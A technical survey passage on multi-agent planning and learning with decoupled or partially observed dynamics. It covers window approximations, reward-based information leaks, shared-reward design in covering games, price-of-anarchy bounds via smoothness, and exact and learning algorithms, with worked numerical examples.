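Filter stability fails because the goal is absorbing. Suppose one robot is certain that it has reached the goal, and another thinks it is equally likely to be at the goal or in a distant cell. Both robots' sensors then read "distant cell". The first robot's belief cannot change. That reading is eight times as likely in the distant cell as at the goal, so the second robot's probability of being at the goal falls from 1/2 to about 1/9, and the distance between the two beliefs grows from 0.50 to 0.89. No positive $\rho$ satisfies the condition, so the theorem does not apply.

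The gridworld result therefore shows that the algorithm can work outside the theory's scope, at least in one small case. It doesn't show that the robots reached an equilibrium, because each robot has about $2.8\times10^{15}$ possible histories, too many to calculate its best deviation. Even when the total reward is high, one robot could still gain by rushing through the centre first.

Both experiments have only two players, so neither tests the main theoretical advantage, which is that the number of samples needed does not grow exponentially with the number of players. Even with two players, the transmission game used 50 million episodes per run and the gridworld 100 million, which is feasible in a simulator but not on a working radio network.

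### Windows when sensors depend on others

Jordan and Kamgarpour remark that their window approximation, unlike the potential argument, doesn't need decoupled dynamics. Their proof doesn't support this, because it calculates a deviating player's best action separately for each joint history, as if that player could see everyone's readings, when it can see only its own.

A small example shows why this matters. Robot 2 turns left or right at random at the first step and repeats that turn at every later step. A window of two readings and one action is enough for this. The system's state at each step records only robot 2's latest turn, and robot 1 observes this state only at the second step. At the last step, robot 1 receives a reward of 1 if it correctly guesses robot 2's direction. Acting earlier incurs a penalty greater than 1.

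The state depends only on the last action, so older information about it is useless, $\rho=1$ and the error term is zero. But robot 1 always guesses correctly if it remembers its glimpse, and only half the time once the glimpse falls outside its window. Filter stability of the joint state therefore does not guarantee that an agent can safely forget what it has learned about the others' behaviour. With independent observations, robot 1 would not get this glimpse.

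In a general game, each agent must form beliefs about the others' private information as well as about the hidden state. In *Nash Approximation Gap in Truncated Infinite-horizon Partially Observable Markov Games*, Sang and Maheshwari (2026) assume that the public belief is stable and does not depend on the players' strategies, that short windows are enough to approximate the private beliefs, and that old private information has little influence on what becomes public. Under these assumptions, an equilibrium among window policies is an approximate equilibrium of the full game.

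The example shows how restrictive the conditions are. One player's action, which everyone sees, determines the distribution from which nature redraws all the other players' local states at each step, so no player's private history helps to predict anything. A packet queue or a battery does not behave this way, because its level depends on its own past.

Agents can also share information. *Internal State-Based Policy Gradient Methods for Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* (Yang and Doan, 2026) studies potential games without decoupled dynamics. The agents contribute part of what they observe to a common memory, and each combines a compressed version of that memory with a compressed record of its own. The average equilibrium gap falls as $1/\sqrt T$ after $T$ updates, down to a floor set by the information lost in compression.

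One of their tests is a broadcast channel where two nodes earn a joint reward of 1 if exactly one of them transmits. The nodes receive noisy signals about collisions, so each node's observation depends on what the other did. Policies with memory did better than policies that used only the current observation. This game still has a potential because both nodes have the same reward. If the nodes were rivals, a collision signal would undermine the argument that a potential exists.

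### What a reward reveals

A player's own reward can reveal what the others did, so Altman and colleagues assume that players do not observe their costs. Jordan and Kamgarpour use each player's rewards for learning but not as an input to its policy. Their equilibrium and the gaps they measured do not account for deviations by a player who reacts to its rewards during an episode.

In the transmission game, the four possible rewards for transmitting all differ, so a user that transmits once can work out from its reward exactly what its own queue held and what the other user did. A user that waits always gets a reward of 0.50 and so learns nothing.

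A two-step version shows how a user could benefit from this. Both queues start full, and each user sees its own queue exactly. If policies ignore rewards, there is an equilibrium in which each user transmits with probability 3/7 at the first step and, if its queue is still full, with probability 0.688 at the second. A queue is full at the second step with probability 0.94 − 0.74 × 3/7 = 0.623, so each user again transmits with overall probability 3/7. At that probability, sending a packet and waiting are worth the same, and each user's expected reward over the two steps is 1.00.

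User 1 now observes its reward, while user 2 keeps its policy. User 1 transmits at the first step, which does not lower its expected reward.

| User 1's first reward | What user 2 did | Probability that queue 2 is still full | Probability that user 2 transmits at step 2 | User 1's best choice if its own packet remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | Transmitted | 0.20 | 0.138 | Transmit, expecting 0.602 |
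| 0.65 | Waited | 0.94 | 0.647 | Wait, for 0.500 |

User 1 gains 0.102 if there was a collision and its packet is still in the queue, which happens with probability 3/7 × 0.2. Its expected total rises from 1.00 to 1.0087, so the old policies are now only an approximate equilibrium, with $\epsilon=0.0087$. The gain is small because a packet rarely survives a transmission, so the information is seldom useful. It would be larger if packets stayed in the queue for longer.

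If both users watch their rewards, there is a new equilibrium:

- At the first step, each user transmits with probability 0.449.
- After a collision, a user transmits again if its packet remains.
- After transmitting alone, a user waits.
- After waiting, a user whose queue is full transmits with probability 0.828.

When both users watch rewards, each again expects exactly 1.00, so the advantage of watching disappears. But each user's second action now depends on the other's first, so in a longer game the queues would become dependent from the third step on, and the results for local policies would no longer apply.

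Household batteries can leak information in the same way, because a household that sees its unit price can infer how much the others bought. The price reveals little when there are many independent households, since their total purchases are predictable, but it may reveal a good deal about the other batteries when the households share the same weather.

The leak is easy to close during training. Jordan and Kamgarpour's algorithm updates policies only between rounds, so a system can record each step's reward and give it to the player after the episode ends, when the states it reveals no longer matter. After training, the designer must either withhold the reward from the controller or ensure that the policy ignores it. The second option is weaker with rivals, because a selfish user can change the policy to use the reward again.

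## Choosing the shared reward

Rival transmitters and households have their own interests, but the designer of a team of robots or sensors sets the agents' rewards. The designer can choose rewards so that the group does well when each agent maximises its own. Zhang and colleagues compare three choices of reward in a game about covering ground and bound how much the group can lose by settling in a poor equilibrium.

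### Three designs for a covering game

In the covering game, $n$ robots move on a grid in which cell $c$ holds treasure of value $w_c$. A robot's local state is its position, from which it covers its own cell and the neighbouring ones. The welfare $v(s)$ at each step is the total value of all cells that at least one robot covers, so a second robot on the same cell adds nothing. Robot $i$'s reward can take one of three forms:

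- Under identical interest, every robot receives the whole of $v(s)$.
- Under marginal contribution, robot $i$ receives $v(s)-v(s_{-i})$, which is the value of the cells that it alone covers.
- Under utility sharing, robot $i$ receives $w_c\,f(k)$ for each cell $c$ it covers, where $k$ is the number of robots covering that cell and $f$ is a decreasing function with $f(1)=1$.

For the sharing rule, Zhang and colleagues use

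$$f(k)=\frac{(k-1)!}{e-1}\sum_{i=k}^{\infty}\frac{1}{i!},$$

which gives 1, 0.418 and 0.254 for one, two and three robots. Two robots on a cell worth 10 get 4.18 each, and nobody gets the rest.

A grid has a single row of four cells, worth 0, 10, 0 and 9. Robot 1 starts in cell 3 and robot 2 in cell 1. Each robot covers only the cell it occupies and moves once, left or right. A robot that moves into a wall stays where it is. The table lists the rewards of robots 1 and 2, in that order, after the move.

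| Robot 1 ends in | Robot 2 ends in | Welfare | Identical interest | Marginal contribution | Utility sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 2 | Cell 1 | 10 | 10, 10 | 10, 0 | 10, 0 |
| Cell 2 | Cell 2 | 10 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 | 4.18, 4.18 |
| Cell 4 | Cell 1 | 9 | 9, 9 | 9, 0 | 9, 0 |
| Cell 4 | Cell 2 | 19 | 19, 19 | 9, 10 | 9, 10 |

Under identical interest, the first and last rows are both equilibria. In the first, robot 1 would lose by leaving cell 2 for cell 4, and robot 2 would gain nothing by joining robot 1 in cell 2. Marginal contribution has the same equilibria, because the term it subtracts, $v(s_{-i})$, does not depend on what robot $i$ does. Utility sharing removes the bad equilibrium in the first row, because robot 2 earns 4.18 by entering cell 2, which makes robot 1 prefer cell 4.

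Sharing can also remove the good equilibrium. If cell 4 is worth 4 instead of 9, the best total is 14, but robot 1 earns more from a share of cell 2 (4.18) than from cell 4 alone (4). Both robots end up in cell 2, with a welfare of 10. Under the other two designs, the outcomes with welfare 14 and 10 are both equilibria. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) defines the price of stability, which compares the best equilibrium with the optimum, whereas the price of anarchy compares the worst equilibrium with the optimum. With identical interest or marginal contribution, the best local policies are always an equilibrium. These designs therefore suit a designer who can steer the agents towards a good equilibrium, for example through their starting policies, while sharing suits one who has to accept whichever equilibrium the agents reach.

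### A condition on single steps

Zhang and colleagues call a game $(\lambda,\mu)$-smooth, with $\lambda>0$ and $\mu\ge0$, if at every step and for any two joint state-action pairs $(s,a)$ and $(s^*,a^*)$

$$\sum_{i=1}^n\big[r_i(s,a)-r_i(s_i^*,s_{-i},a_i^*,a_{-i})\big]\le(1+\mu)\,v(s,a)-\lambda\,v(s^*,a^*).$$

The left side compares each agent's current reward with what it would get if it alone switched to its part of the alternative $(s^*,a^*)$. If the agents do not gain from such switches on average, the left side is at least zero, so the current welfare cannot be far below that of the alternative, and the price of anarchy is at least $\lambda/(1+\mu)$.

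We can check the condition cell by cell in the covering game. Suppose $k\ge1$ robots cover a cell of value 1 in $s$, and at least one covers it in $s^*$. The left side is then at most $kf(k)-f(k+1)$, so the condition holds with $\lambda=1$ and $\mu$ equal to the largest value of this difference over $k$. The remaining cases give weaker requirements. Marginal contribution has $f(1)=1$ and $f(k)=0$ for larger $k$, so $\mu=1$ and the bound is 1/2. Identical interest has the same equilibria and hence the same bound. With the sharing rule above, the difference is $1/(e-1)\approx0.58$ for every $k$, so the bound is $1-1/e\approx0.63$.

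That rule covers teams of any size, but an even split is better for exactly two robots. Because no third robot can arrive, only the differences $1-f(2)$ and $f(2)$ matter. Setting $f(2)=1/2$ makes both equal to 1/2, which gives a bound of 2/3.

### Where the proof needs independence

Let $\pi^N$ be a Nash equilibrium, $\pi^*$ the best set of local policies, and $W$ the expected total welfare.

1. No agent gains by deviating to its part of $\pi^*$, so $0\le\sum_i\big[V_i(\pi^N)-V_i(\pi_i^*,\pi_{-i}^N)\big]$.
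2. Simulate two separate runs, $(s,a)$ under $\pi^N$ and $(s^*,a^*)$ under $\pi^*$. If agent $i$ deviates, its expected reward equals the one obtained by splicing its own path from the second run into the other agents' paths from the first:

$$V_i(\pi_i^*,\pi_{-i}^N)=\mathbb{E}\sum_{h=1}^H r_{i}(s_{i,h}^*,s_{-i,h},a_{i,h}^*,a_{-i,h}).$$

3. Apply the smoothness condition to each step of the two runs and add up. This gives $0\le(1+\mu)W(\pi^N)-\lambda W(\pi^*)$, and rearranging gives the bound.

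Only step 2 needs independent trajectories. If the other agents could see agent $i$ and react, or if agent $i$ could block them, the spliced run would never occur.

Suppose two robots each guard a cell worth 1. Two other cells, worth 50 each, lie behind a door that opens only if both robots push it at the same time. A robot that pushes alone earns nothing. If both guard, the welfare is 2 and neither gains by pushing alone. If both push, the welfare is 100. The reward at each step is an ordinary covering reward and satisfies the smoothness condition, but the price of anarchy is at most 0.02 because each robot's next position depends on whether the other pushes.

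If the agents' available gains from deviating add up to $\epsilon$, the welfare guarantee drops by at most $\epsilon/(1+\mu)$. Zhang and colleagues leave coarse correlated equilibria to future work, but the same steps cover them if the correlated behaviour is a random choice among sets of local policies, because a deviating agent's path is still independent of the others' paths, however the others coordinate.

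The condition is also useful where nobody designs the reward. In the two-user transmission game, assume that each user knows its queue and never transmits from an empty one. If one user sends a packet and the other waits, their total reward is 1.15. The sender gets 0.30 if the other user also transmits, and the waiting user gets 0.50 if the other user transmits, which adds up to 0.80. No other combination of actions has a lower ratio, so the game is smooth with $\lambda=0.80/1.15$ and $\mu=0$. Every equilibrium therefore achieves at least 69% of the best total for local policies.

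*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* recommends checking smoothness once, before deployment, and then letting agents learn independently, relying on the welfare bound. This is sound only if learning converges. Agents who keep switching to their best responses may cycle forever, and *Quality of Non-Convergent Best Response Processes in Multi-Agent Systems through Sink Equilibrium* (2024) proves that smoothness alone then gives no useful guarantee. The three covering designs avoid such cycles because each has a potential at every step, which extends to the whole game under local policies. The potential is $v$ for the first two designs and the sum of $w_c\,[f(1)+\dots+f(k)]$ over the covered cells for utility sharing.

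### Three robots on a 7 × 7 grid

Zhang and colleagues simulated three robots that start at random positions and move for ten steps. Three corners of the grid each contain three treasures, and each treasure is worth 1. Each robot covers the 3 × 3 block around it. It moves as intended with probability 2/3 and otherwise moves in one of the four directions at random.

Under all three designs, the robots learned policies from which they could gain almost nothing by deviating, and total welfare was about 50. Zhang and colleagues compare this with a welfare of about 70. The ratio is 0.71, above the bound of 0.63 for utility sharing.

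The paper does not explain where the 70 comes from. A rough calculation suggests it is an upper bound rather than an achievable total. A lone robot that heads for the nearest treasure corner covers about 23 in ten steps, so three robots that never overlapped would cover about 70. Random starting positions often put two robots closest to the same corner, so the true optimum is lower and the learned policies are better than the ratio suggests. The 0.71 is also not a measured price of anarchy, because the robots may not have reached the worst equilibrium. The three designs performed about equally well here, so the simulation gives no reason to prefer one.

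### Two good stage games that combine badly

Zhang and colleagues show with a small example that calculating the price of anarchy of each step's game is not a substitute for a smoothness analysis, even with decoupled transitions and local policies.

Two agents each choose A or B at step 1. An agent that chose A is in state X at steps 2 and 3, and one that chose B is in state Y. Both agents receive the same reward, which depends only on their states.

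| Choices at step 1 | Reward at step 2 | Reward at step 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both A | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| One A, one B | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both B | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Step 2 can be treated as its own game in which the agents pick X or Y directly. Matching in either state is an equilibrium with a reward of 2. Each agent tossing a fair coin is also an equilibrium, but its expected reward is 1, so the price of anarchy is 1/2. At step 3, Y is better for each agent whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is the optimum and the price of anarchy is 1.

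In the whole game, one choice determines both rewards. If the other agent chooses A with probability $p$, the expected reward is $2p+(1-p)=1+p$ for A and $p+4(1-p)=4-3p$ for B. These are equal at $p=3/4$, so there is an equilibrium in which each agent chooses A with probability 3/4 and has an expected reward of 1.75. The optimum is 4, so the price of anarchy is $1.75/4=7/16$, which is lower than in either stage game.

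Most of the loss occurs at step 3, where the agents collect 0.5 on average out of a possible 2. The price of anarchy for that step is 1, but it applies only to agents in equilibrium there. These agents are not, because they chose their states partly to earn reward at step 2. Smoothness avoids this problem because it restricts the rewards in all states, not only in equilibrium. Both steps satisfy the smoothness condition with $\lambda=1$ and $\mu=2$, which gives a valid bound of 1/3.

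### What agents lose by not seeing one another

All these bounds compare an equilibrium with the best *local* policies. Agents that saw the whole state could do better. Suppose site A is worth 10 and site B is worth 5, and the team collects each value once, at the end. Robot 1 heads for A and arrives with probability 1/2, and robot 2 can then reach either site. If robot 2 can see whether robot 1 arrived, it picks B after a success and A after a failure, and the expected reward is $0.5\times15+0.5\times10=12.5$. If it cannot, the expected reward is 10 whichever site it picks.

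*Solving Transition-Independent Multi-agent MDPs with Sparse Interactions* (Scharpff, Roijers and colleagues, 2015) compares exact optimal local policies with exact optimal fully informed policies for road maintenance. Two contractors each have their own tasks, which may run late, and they pay a joint fine for the traffic disruption that simultaneous works cause. On 3,000 random problems with three to five steps, the two kinds of policy were equally good in about half the cases. On 1,000 problems in which delays caused disruption unless the contractors reacted to each other, local policies lost about 33% of the reward on average and up to 75%. Scharpff and colleagues built the second set to require coordination, so those losses describe difficult cases rather than typical ones.

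In smooth games, the loss from using local policies is bounded, because the argument above proves a stronger result than Zhang and colleagues state. Let $\pi^*$ be the best policies for agents who see everything. Step 2 uses only how often agent $i$ visits each of its own states and takes each action there, at each time step. With decoupled transitions, agent $i$ can match those frequencies with a local policy, by taking each action in each local state as often as it does under $\pi^*$. The bounds of 1/2 and $1-1/e$ therefore also hold against the fully informed optimum, so the best local policies in any covering game achieve at least 63% of that optimum. The losses of up to 75% in the maintenance problems are consistent with this, because the fines there grow faster than the number of overlapping works and the smoothness condition need not hold.

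### Teams with diminishing returns

A covering reward is submodular, which means that an extra agent adds no more to a large team than to a smaller team contained in it. It is also monotone, which means that an extra agent never reduces the total. These two properties are enough for useful guarantees. The guarantees can fail if the reward penalizes collisions, because an extra agent may then lower the total.

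*Decentralized Planning in Stochastic Environments with Submodular Rewards* (Kumar, Varakantham and Kumar, 2017) proves that, for agents with decoupled transitions, any Nash equilibrium achieves at least half the best total reward if the sum of the agents' rewards has these properties and each agent receives at least its marginal contribution. The paper reports this as a price of anarchy of 2, which is the optimal total divided by the equilibrium total.

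Their other guarantee concerns a greedy method for a team with one planner. The planner chooses the first agent's policy as if that agent were alone, then chooses each later agent's policy to add the most reward to those already chosen. Each choice is an ordinary MDP over one agent's local states. The resulting team achieves at least half the optimal reward. The argument combines the greedy team and the optimal team on the same map, in separate runs. Together they achieve at least as much as the optimal team alone. When the optimal team is added to the greedy team, its agent $i$ adds at most what it would have added when the planner was choosing policy $i$, because fewer agents were in place then. The planner chose the policy that added the most at that step, so agent $i$ of the optimal team adds no more than agent $i$ of the greedy team did. Summed over all agents, the optimal team adds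 at most the greedy team's total, so the optimum is at most twice that total.

The same reasoning limits how much better the optimum can be than a finished plan. For each agent, the planner calculates how much the best extra copy of that agent would add. The optimum is at most the plan's value plus these gains. In the four-cell row, suppose robot 1 is in cell 2 and robot 2 is in cell 1, which is worth 10. An extra robot 1 could add 9 in cell 4, and an extra robot 2 could add nothing, so the optimum is at most 19. For the plan that achieves 19, both gains are zero, which proves it optimal. In tests, Kumar and colleagues could guarantee up to about 90% of the optimum for patrols on a rail network, and between 57% and 76% for sensors tracking moving targets.

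*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Submodular Reward* proves that the greedy method's local policies achieve at least half the reward of the best fully informed team, minus an error from estimating the earlier agents' behaviour with simulated runs. With $K$ agents, $H$ steps and a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, the error is at most $\epsilon KH$ if the planner simulates about $\frac{1}{2\epsilon^2}\log\frac{2K|S||A|H}{\delta}$ runs. Here $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions for one agent, and $\delta$ is the probability of failure. For ten agents, ten steps, ten local states, two actions, $\epsilon=0.01$ and $\delta=0.05$, about 56,000 runs keep the error to at most 1, out of a maximum total reward of 10.

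These results assume that the total reward is a sum over steps. That rules out tasks in which repeated visits lose value over time, such as drones that monitor traffic, since checking a road again one minute later reveals little. Zolfimoselo, Geroliminis and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Submodular Trajectory Rewards*, allow the reward to depend on the whole set of visits. Each drone then needs some memory, and the guarantee depends on how long old visits matter. They define $c_m$ as the largest fraction by which visits more than $m$ steps ago can reduce the value of a current visit. If each drone remembers its own last $m$ positions, a version of the greedy method achieves at least

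$$\frac{1-c_m}{2-c_m}$$

of the fully informed optimum, again minus an estimation error.

In the traffic example, a road last visited $\ell$ steps ago has recovered to a fraction $1-e^{-\beta\ell}$ of its maximum value, and $c_m=e^{-\beta(m+1)}$. For $\beta=0.4$, the guarantee is 25% without memory and 44% with a memory of $m=3$ steps. It approaches 50% as the memory grows, but the computation grows exponentially with $m$. If roads never recover, $c_m=1$ for any memory shorter than the whole run, and the guarantee falls to zero.

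Zolfimoselo and colleagues also compared their local policies, with $m=3$, with neural-network policies that see the positions of all drones, on a 20 × 20 road grid over 20 steps. With equal computing time, the two were about equally good for up to six drones, and the local policies were better for ten or more. With 20 times as much computing time, the policies that see all drones were up to 6% better with 15 or fewer drones but still worse with 30. Information about other drones was therefore useful, but with many drones it was harder to learn a good policy with it than without it.

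## Choosing an algorithm

Which algorithm to use depends on whether the planner knows the transition laws and rewards, whether the agents form a team or compete, and what each agent sees while it acts. A planner who knows the model can compute the best policies for a small team exactly. If nobody knows the model, the agents have to learn by acting, and they can reach a Nash equilibrium if the rewards have a potential at every step. The guarantee for arbitrary rewards is weaker.

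### Exact planning for a team: the coverage set algorithm

The 2004 paper by Becker and colleagues covers teams in which each agent sees its own local state and the joint reward is a list of bonuses and penalties. Each entry names one event per agent involved, such as collecting data at a certain site, and the amount the team gains or loses if all of these events happen. Another agent's policy then matters only through the probabilities of its listed events.

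Suppose two rovers can photograph opposite sides of a rock. The two pictures together are worth 10, and one picture alone is worth nothing. If rover 2 takes its picture with probability $x$, taking the other one adds $10x$ to rover 1's expected reward. Rover 1 therefore faces an ordinary MDP with this amount added to its reward, which Becker and colleagues call an augmented MDP. Suppose that these are its only useful plans:

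| Rover 1's plan | Value of its own sites | Probability of photographing the rock | Total value to rover 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip the rock | 8 | 0 | $8$ |
| Own site first, then the rock if time remains | 6 | 0.5 | $6+5x$ |
| Rock first | 3 | 1 | $3+10x$ |

The planner does not have this table at the start. It can only solve the augmented MDP for one value of $x$ at a time, and it proceeds as follows:

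1. It solves the MDP at the two extremes. At $x=0$ the best plan is to skip the rock, and at $x=1$ it is to go to the rock first.
2. The values of these two plans are straight lines in $x$, which cross at $x=0.5$. The planner solves the MDP there and finds a new plan, "own site first", which is worth 8.5 instead of 8.
3. The new line crosses the other two at $x=0.4$ and $x=0.6$. Solving the MDP at these points yields nothing better, so the list of plans is complete.
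4. For each plan on the list, the planner computes rover 2's best response and keeps the pair with the highest total.

Because the values are linear, a plan that is optimal at both ends of an interval is optimal everywhere in between, so the search can stop at step 3. The resulting list is the optimal coverage set, which contains a best response to anything rover 2 might do.

Suppose rover 2 can either skip the rock and earn 5 at its own sites, or earn 3 at its own sites and photograph the rock with probability 0.9.

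| Rover 1's plan | Total if rover 2 skips the rock | Total if rover 2 goes to the rock |
|---|---|---|
| Skip the rock | 13 | 11 |
| Own site first | 11 | 13.5 |
| Rock first | 8 | 15 |

The algorithm returns the pair of plans worth 15. A planner that improved one rover's plan at a time could stop at 13, where both rovers skip the rock and neither gains by changing alone. The coverage set also shows how robust each plan is. Rover 1 should go to the rock first as long as rover 2 will take its picture with probability above 0.6, so rover 2 needs to report a change of plan only if that probability falls below 0.6.

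With two shared sites, $x$ becomes a pair of probabilities and the lines become planes. In general, each joint reward the agent takes part in adds one dimension, and the number of crossing points to check grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. A reward that depends on which rover finishes first requires especially heavy computation, because it needs a separate entry for every possible finishing time.

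Becker and colleagues tested the algorithm on 200 random problems with two rovers, each with five sites and 50 local states. They tried to solve each problem with two, three and four shared sites, stopping when the coverage set exceeded 600 policies.

| Shared sites | Problems solved | Average size of the coverage set |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 59 |
| 3 | 79% | 217 |
| 4 | 76% | 230 |

Problems with four shared sites took from about 1.5 seconds to about 4 hours to solve on a 2.8 GHz Pentium 4. Problems are hardest when a shared site is worth about as much as the alternatives. If the pair of pictures in the example were worth 2 instead of 10, rover 1 would skip the rock whatever rover 2 did, and the coverage set would contain a single plan.

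The algorithm spends most of its time proving that its list of policies is complete. With four shared sites, it solved about 230 MDPs on average to find the policies and about 52,000 to check that none was missing. A user who doesn't need the proof can therefore stop early. After 1,000 intersection calculations, out of an average of 18 million, the algorithm had already found the best joint policy in 88% of these problems and was within 1% of the optimum in the rest.

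With more than two agents, the planner needs coverage sets for enough agents that every joint reward involves at most one agent without a set. In the example with three rovers and three border sites, each pair of rovers shares one site, so two rovers need coverage sets. The planner then tries every pair of policies from the two sets, which would be about 3,500 pairs if each set had 59 policies.

### Searching over distributions of states

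The coverage set algorithm becomes slow when agents interact through many rewards. Petrik and Zilberstein's bilinear program is often faster but still relies on joint rewards being sparse. *Scaling Up Decentralized MDPs Through Heuristic Search* (Dibangoye, Amato and Doniec, 2012) presents an algorithm that does not enumerate each agent's policies in advance.

The occupancy state at each step is the probability distribution over the team's joint states. A decision rule gives every agent a table that assigns an action to each of its local states. The current occupancy state and the decision rule fully determine the next occupancy state, even though the agents' actual states are random. For example, if both users in the transmission game send every packet at once, the probability that a queue is full falls from 0.5 to 0.163 in one step. Planning for the team therefore becomes a search for the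 best sequence of decision rules in a problem without randomness.

The method relies on Goldman and Zilberstein's result that agents need only their current local state and the time to act optimally. They proved it for an agent whose teammates also ignore their histories, and Dibangoye, Amato and Doniec extended it to teammates following any policies.

The search builds a tree whose nodes are occupancy states. Each node has an upper and a lower bound on the reward still obtainable from there. The planner repeats three steps until the two bounds at the root differ by less than a chosen $\epsilon$:

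1. Starting from the initial distribution, it follows the decision rule with the highest upper bound at each step.
2. It updates the upper bounds of the nodes that it passes.
3. It works back along the path and raises the lower bounds to match the reward that the path actually achieves.

This avoids examining most plans. In the transmission game each user has four possible tables, so there are 16 decision rules per step and about 17 million plans over six steps. With ten agents that each have ten states and two actions, there are $2^{100}$ decision rules at a single step, which is too many to list. The planner therefore uses constraint optimisation to build a good rule one table entry at a time.

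In the 2012 version, the bound at an occupancy state improved only when the search visited that exact state. Dibangoye, Amato and colleagues removed this limitation in *Producing Efficient Error-bounded Solutions for Transition Independent Decentralized MDPs* (2013). A fixed plan's expected reward is an average over joint states, so it is linear in the occupancy state. The best plan's value is the maximum of these linear functions, like the upper edge of the lines in the rover example. A plan evaluated at one occupancy state therefore gives a lower bound at every other.

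The 2012 algorithm solved problems with up to 10 agents, and the 2013 algorithm solved problems with up to 14. Both were several orders of magnitude faster than earlier exact methods. The 2013 paper also covers tasks without a fixed end, representing the policy as a sequence of decision rules that eventually repeats. This generality requires the occupancy state to be a distribution over joint states. Fourteen agents with two local states each have 16,384 joint states, but with ten local states each they would have $10^{14}$. If the agents' starting states are independent, the planner can store the distribution as a product of local ones, but the value is linear only in the joint distribution.

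If the reward has diminishing returns and half of the optimum is good enough, the greedy method from the previous section is much cheaper.

### Teams that see the whole state

If teammates can communicate freely, each can act on the joint state. Scharpff and colleagues developed an exact method for this case, with the road contractors as their main example. The case is difficult because informed agents react to one another, so the value of the best joint policy does not split into separate values for each agent.

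The total reward of any single run can, however, be split among the agents, because it is a sum of private and joint rewards and each joint reward can be assigned to one of the agents involved. For each agent, the method builds a conditional return graph that lists the agent's possible local transitions and their rewards. The graph distinguishes between the other agents' actions only where they change the reward. If contractor 2 can work on road A, B or C, and only work on road A disrupts contractor 1's project, contractor 1's graph needs one branch for road A and one for roads B and C together.

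The size of such a graph is at most of order

$$h\,|A|\,|S|^2\,(\alpha\beta)^w,$$

where $h$ is the number of steps, $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions for one agent, and $w$ is the largest number of other agents in a joint reward. The numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$ count how many of another agent's actions and state changes can affect such a reward. For four agents with ten states and two actions over five steps, and with $w=1$ and $\alpha\beta=2$, this is about 2,000. A table of all joint transitions would have about $8\times10^9$ entries.

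The search algorithm, called CoRe, then uses the graphs in two ways:

- **Pruning.** Each graph gives the highest and lowest total reward that its agent can still collect, and these add up to bounds for the team. If one joint action leads to a total between 13 and 16 and another leads to exactly 12.5, the search can drop the latter.
- **Splitting.** Once contractors have finished all the tasks that could disrupt one another, no joint reward connects them any more. The search then plans for each of them separately.

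Scharpff and colleagues compared CoRe with SPUDD, a general MDP solver that stores rewards compactly, on 1,200 maintenance problems with two to four agents, three tasks per agent and 5 to 10 steps, with a 30-minute limit per problem. CoRe failed on 3.4% of the problems that SPUDD solved, while SPUDD failed on 63.9% of those that CoRe solved, including all the problems with four agents. In another set of problems, each agent interacted with at most three others, and only through their first tasks. CoRe solved about a quarter of the ten-agent problems with four steps in this set, whereas earlier methods had reached only five agents. These results depend on interactions being sparse and one-off. If tasks could recur, the contractors might never stop affecting one another, and the search would rarely split.

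### Learning in potential games: soft policy iteration

When agents don't know the model but their rewards have a potential at every step, they can learn an equilibrium with multi-agent soft policy iteration. This is the method of Zhang and colleagues on which the window algorithm in the section on partial sensing builds. It works in the same rounds, but each agent sees its own local state exactly and so needs no window. At the end of a round, each agent mixes its current policy with the greedy one, which always takes the action with the highest estimated value:

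$$\pi_i^{\text{new}}=(1-\eta)\,\pi_i+\eta\,\pi_i^{\text{greedy}}.$$

The agents estimate their transition laws only once, from an initial batch of episodes in which they all act at random. This is possible because transitions are decoupled, so an agent's transition law stays the same when the others change their policies. The averaged reward does change, so the agents must estimate it again in every round.

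To see why the agents move only part of the way, suppose two robots each choose site A or site B, and both earn 1 if they choose different sites.

| | Robot 2 at A | Robot 2 at B |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot 1 at A** | 0 | 1 |
| **Robot 1 at B** | 1 | 0 |

Both robots start by choosing A with probability 0.9, so each prefers B. If both adopt the greedy policy completely ($\eta=1$), they meet at B. Each then prefers A, so they meet there next, and they keep alternating forever. With $\eta=0.1$, they approach an equilibrium instead.

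| Round | Probability of A, full step | Expected reward | Probability of A, step of 0.1 | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.900 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.810 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.729 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.656 | 0.45 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0.478 | 0.50 |

From round 6 on, the probability moves back and forth around 1/2, and it settles there if the step size shrinks over time. It is an equilibrium for both robots to toss a fair coin, but this earns only half of the best possible reward. The robots can do better if their starting probabilities differ. If they start at 0.9 and 0.6, small steps lead robot 1 to A and robot 2 to B, but with full steps they still cycle.

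Updating the agents one at a time would also prevent the cycle, because in a potential game every improvement by one agent alone raises the potential. For a planner who knows the model, the simplest method is to compute the agents' exact best responses one after another. Agents that learn without communicating have no way to agree on turns.

### What soft policy iteration requires

Zhang and colleagues prove that at least one of the policies produced along the way is an $\epsilon$-approximate equilibrium, where $\epsilon$ bounds the sum of all agents' possible gains. Up to logarithmic factors, the number of episodes needed is of order

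$$\frac{n^4H^7}{c^6\epsilon^4}+\frac{n^2S^2A^2H^6}{c^4\epsilon^2},$$

where $S$ and $A$ are the largest numbers of local states and actions. The first term counts the episodes in the learning rounds and the second counts the random episodes at the start. (The paper's own summary has $H^4/c^2$ in the second term, but its proof needs $H^6/c^4$.) The number of agents enters only as a power, and the joint state space does not appear.

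The weak point is the constant $c$, the smallest probability with which any policy visits any local state at any step. In the covering game with three robots on a 7 × 7 grid, Zhang and colleagues give $c=\frac{1}{49}\times(\frac16)^{10}$, or about $3\times10^{-10}$. Even for $\epsilon=1$, the first term then exceeds $10^{65}$ episodes. Four combinations of cell and direction lead into each cell, and a robot moves in each direction with probability at least 1/12. Counting all four raises $c$ to at least $\frac{1}{49}\times(\frac13)^{9}\approx10^{-6}$, but the first term is still above $10^{44}$.

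The simulation used 82,000 episodes, made up of 50,000 random episodes and 40 rounds of 800, after which the robots could gain almost nothing by deviating. The algorithm can therefore work far better than its guarantee. The simulation probably used larger steps than the theorem allows. The theorem's step size is $1/(2nH^{3/2}\sqrt t)$ in round $t$, and 40 rounds of such steps would leave about 94% of the original random policy in place.

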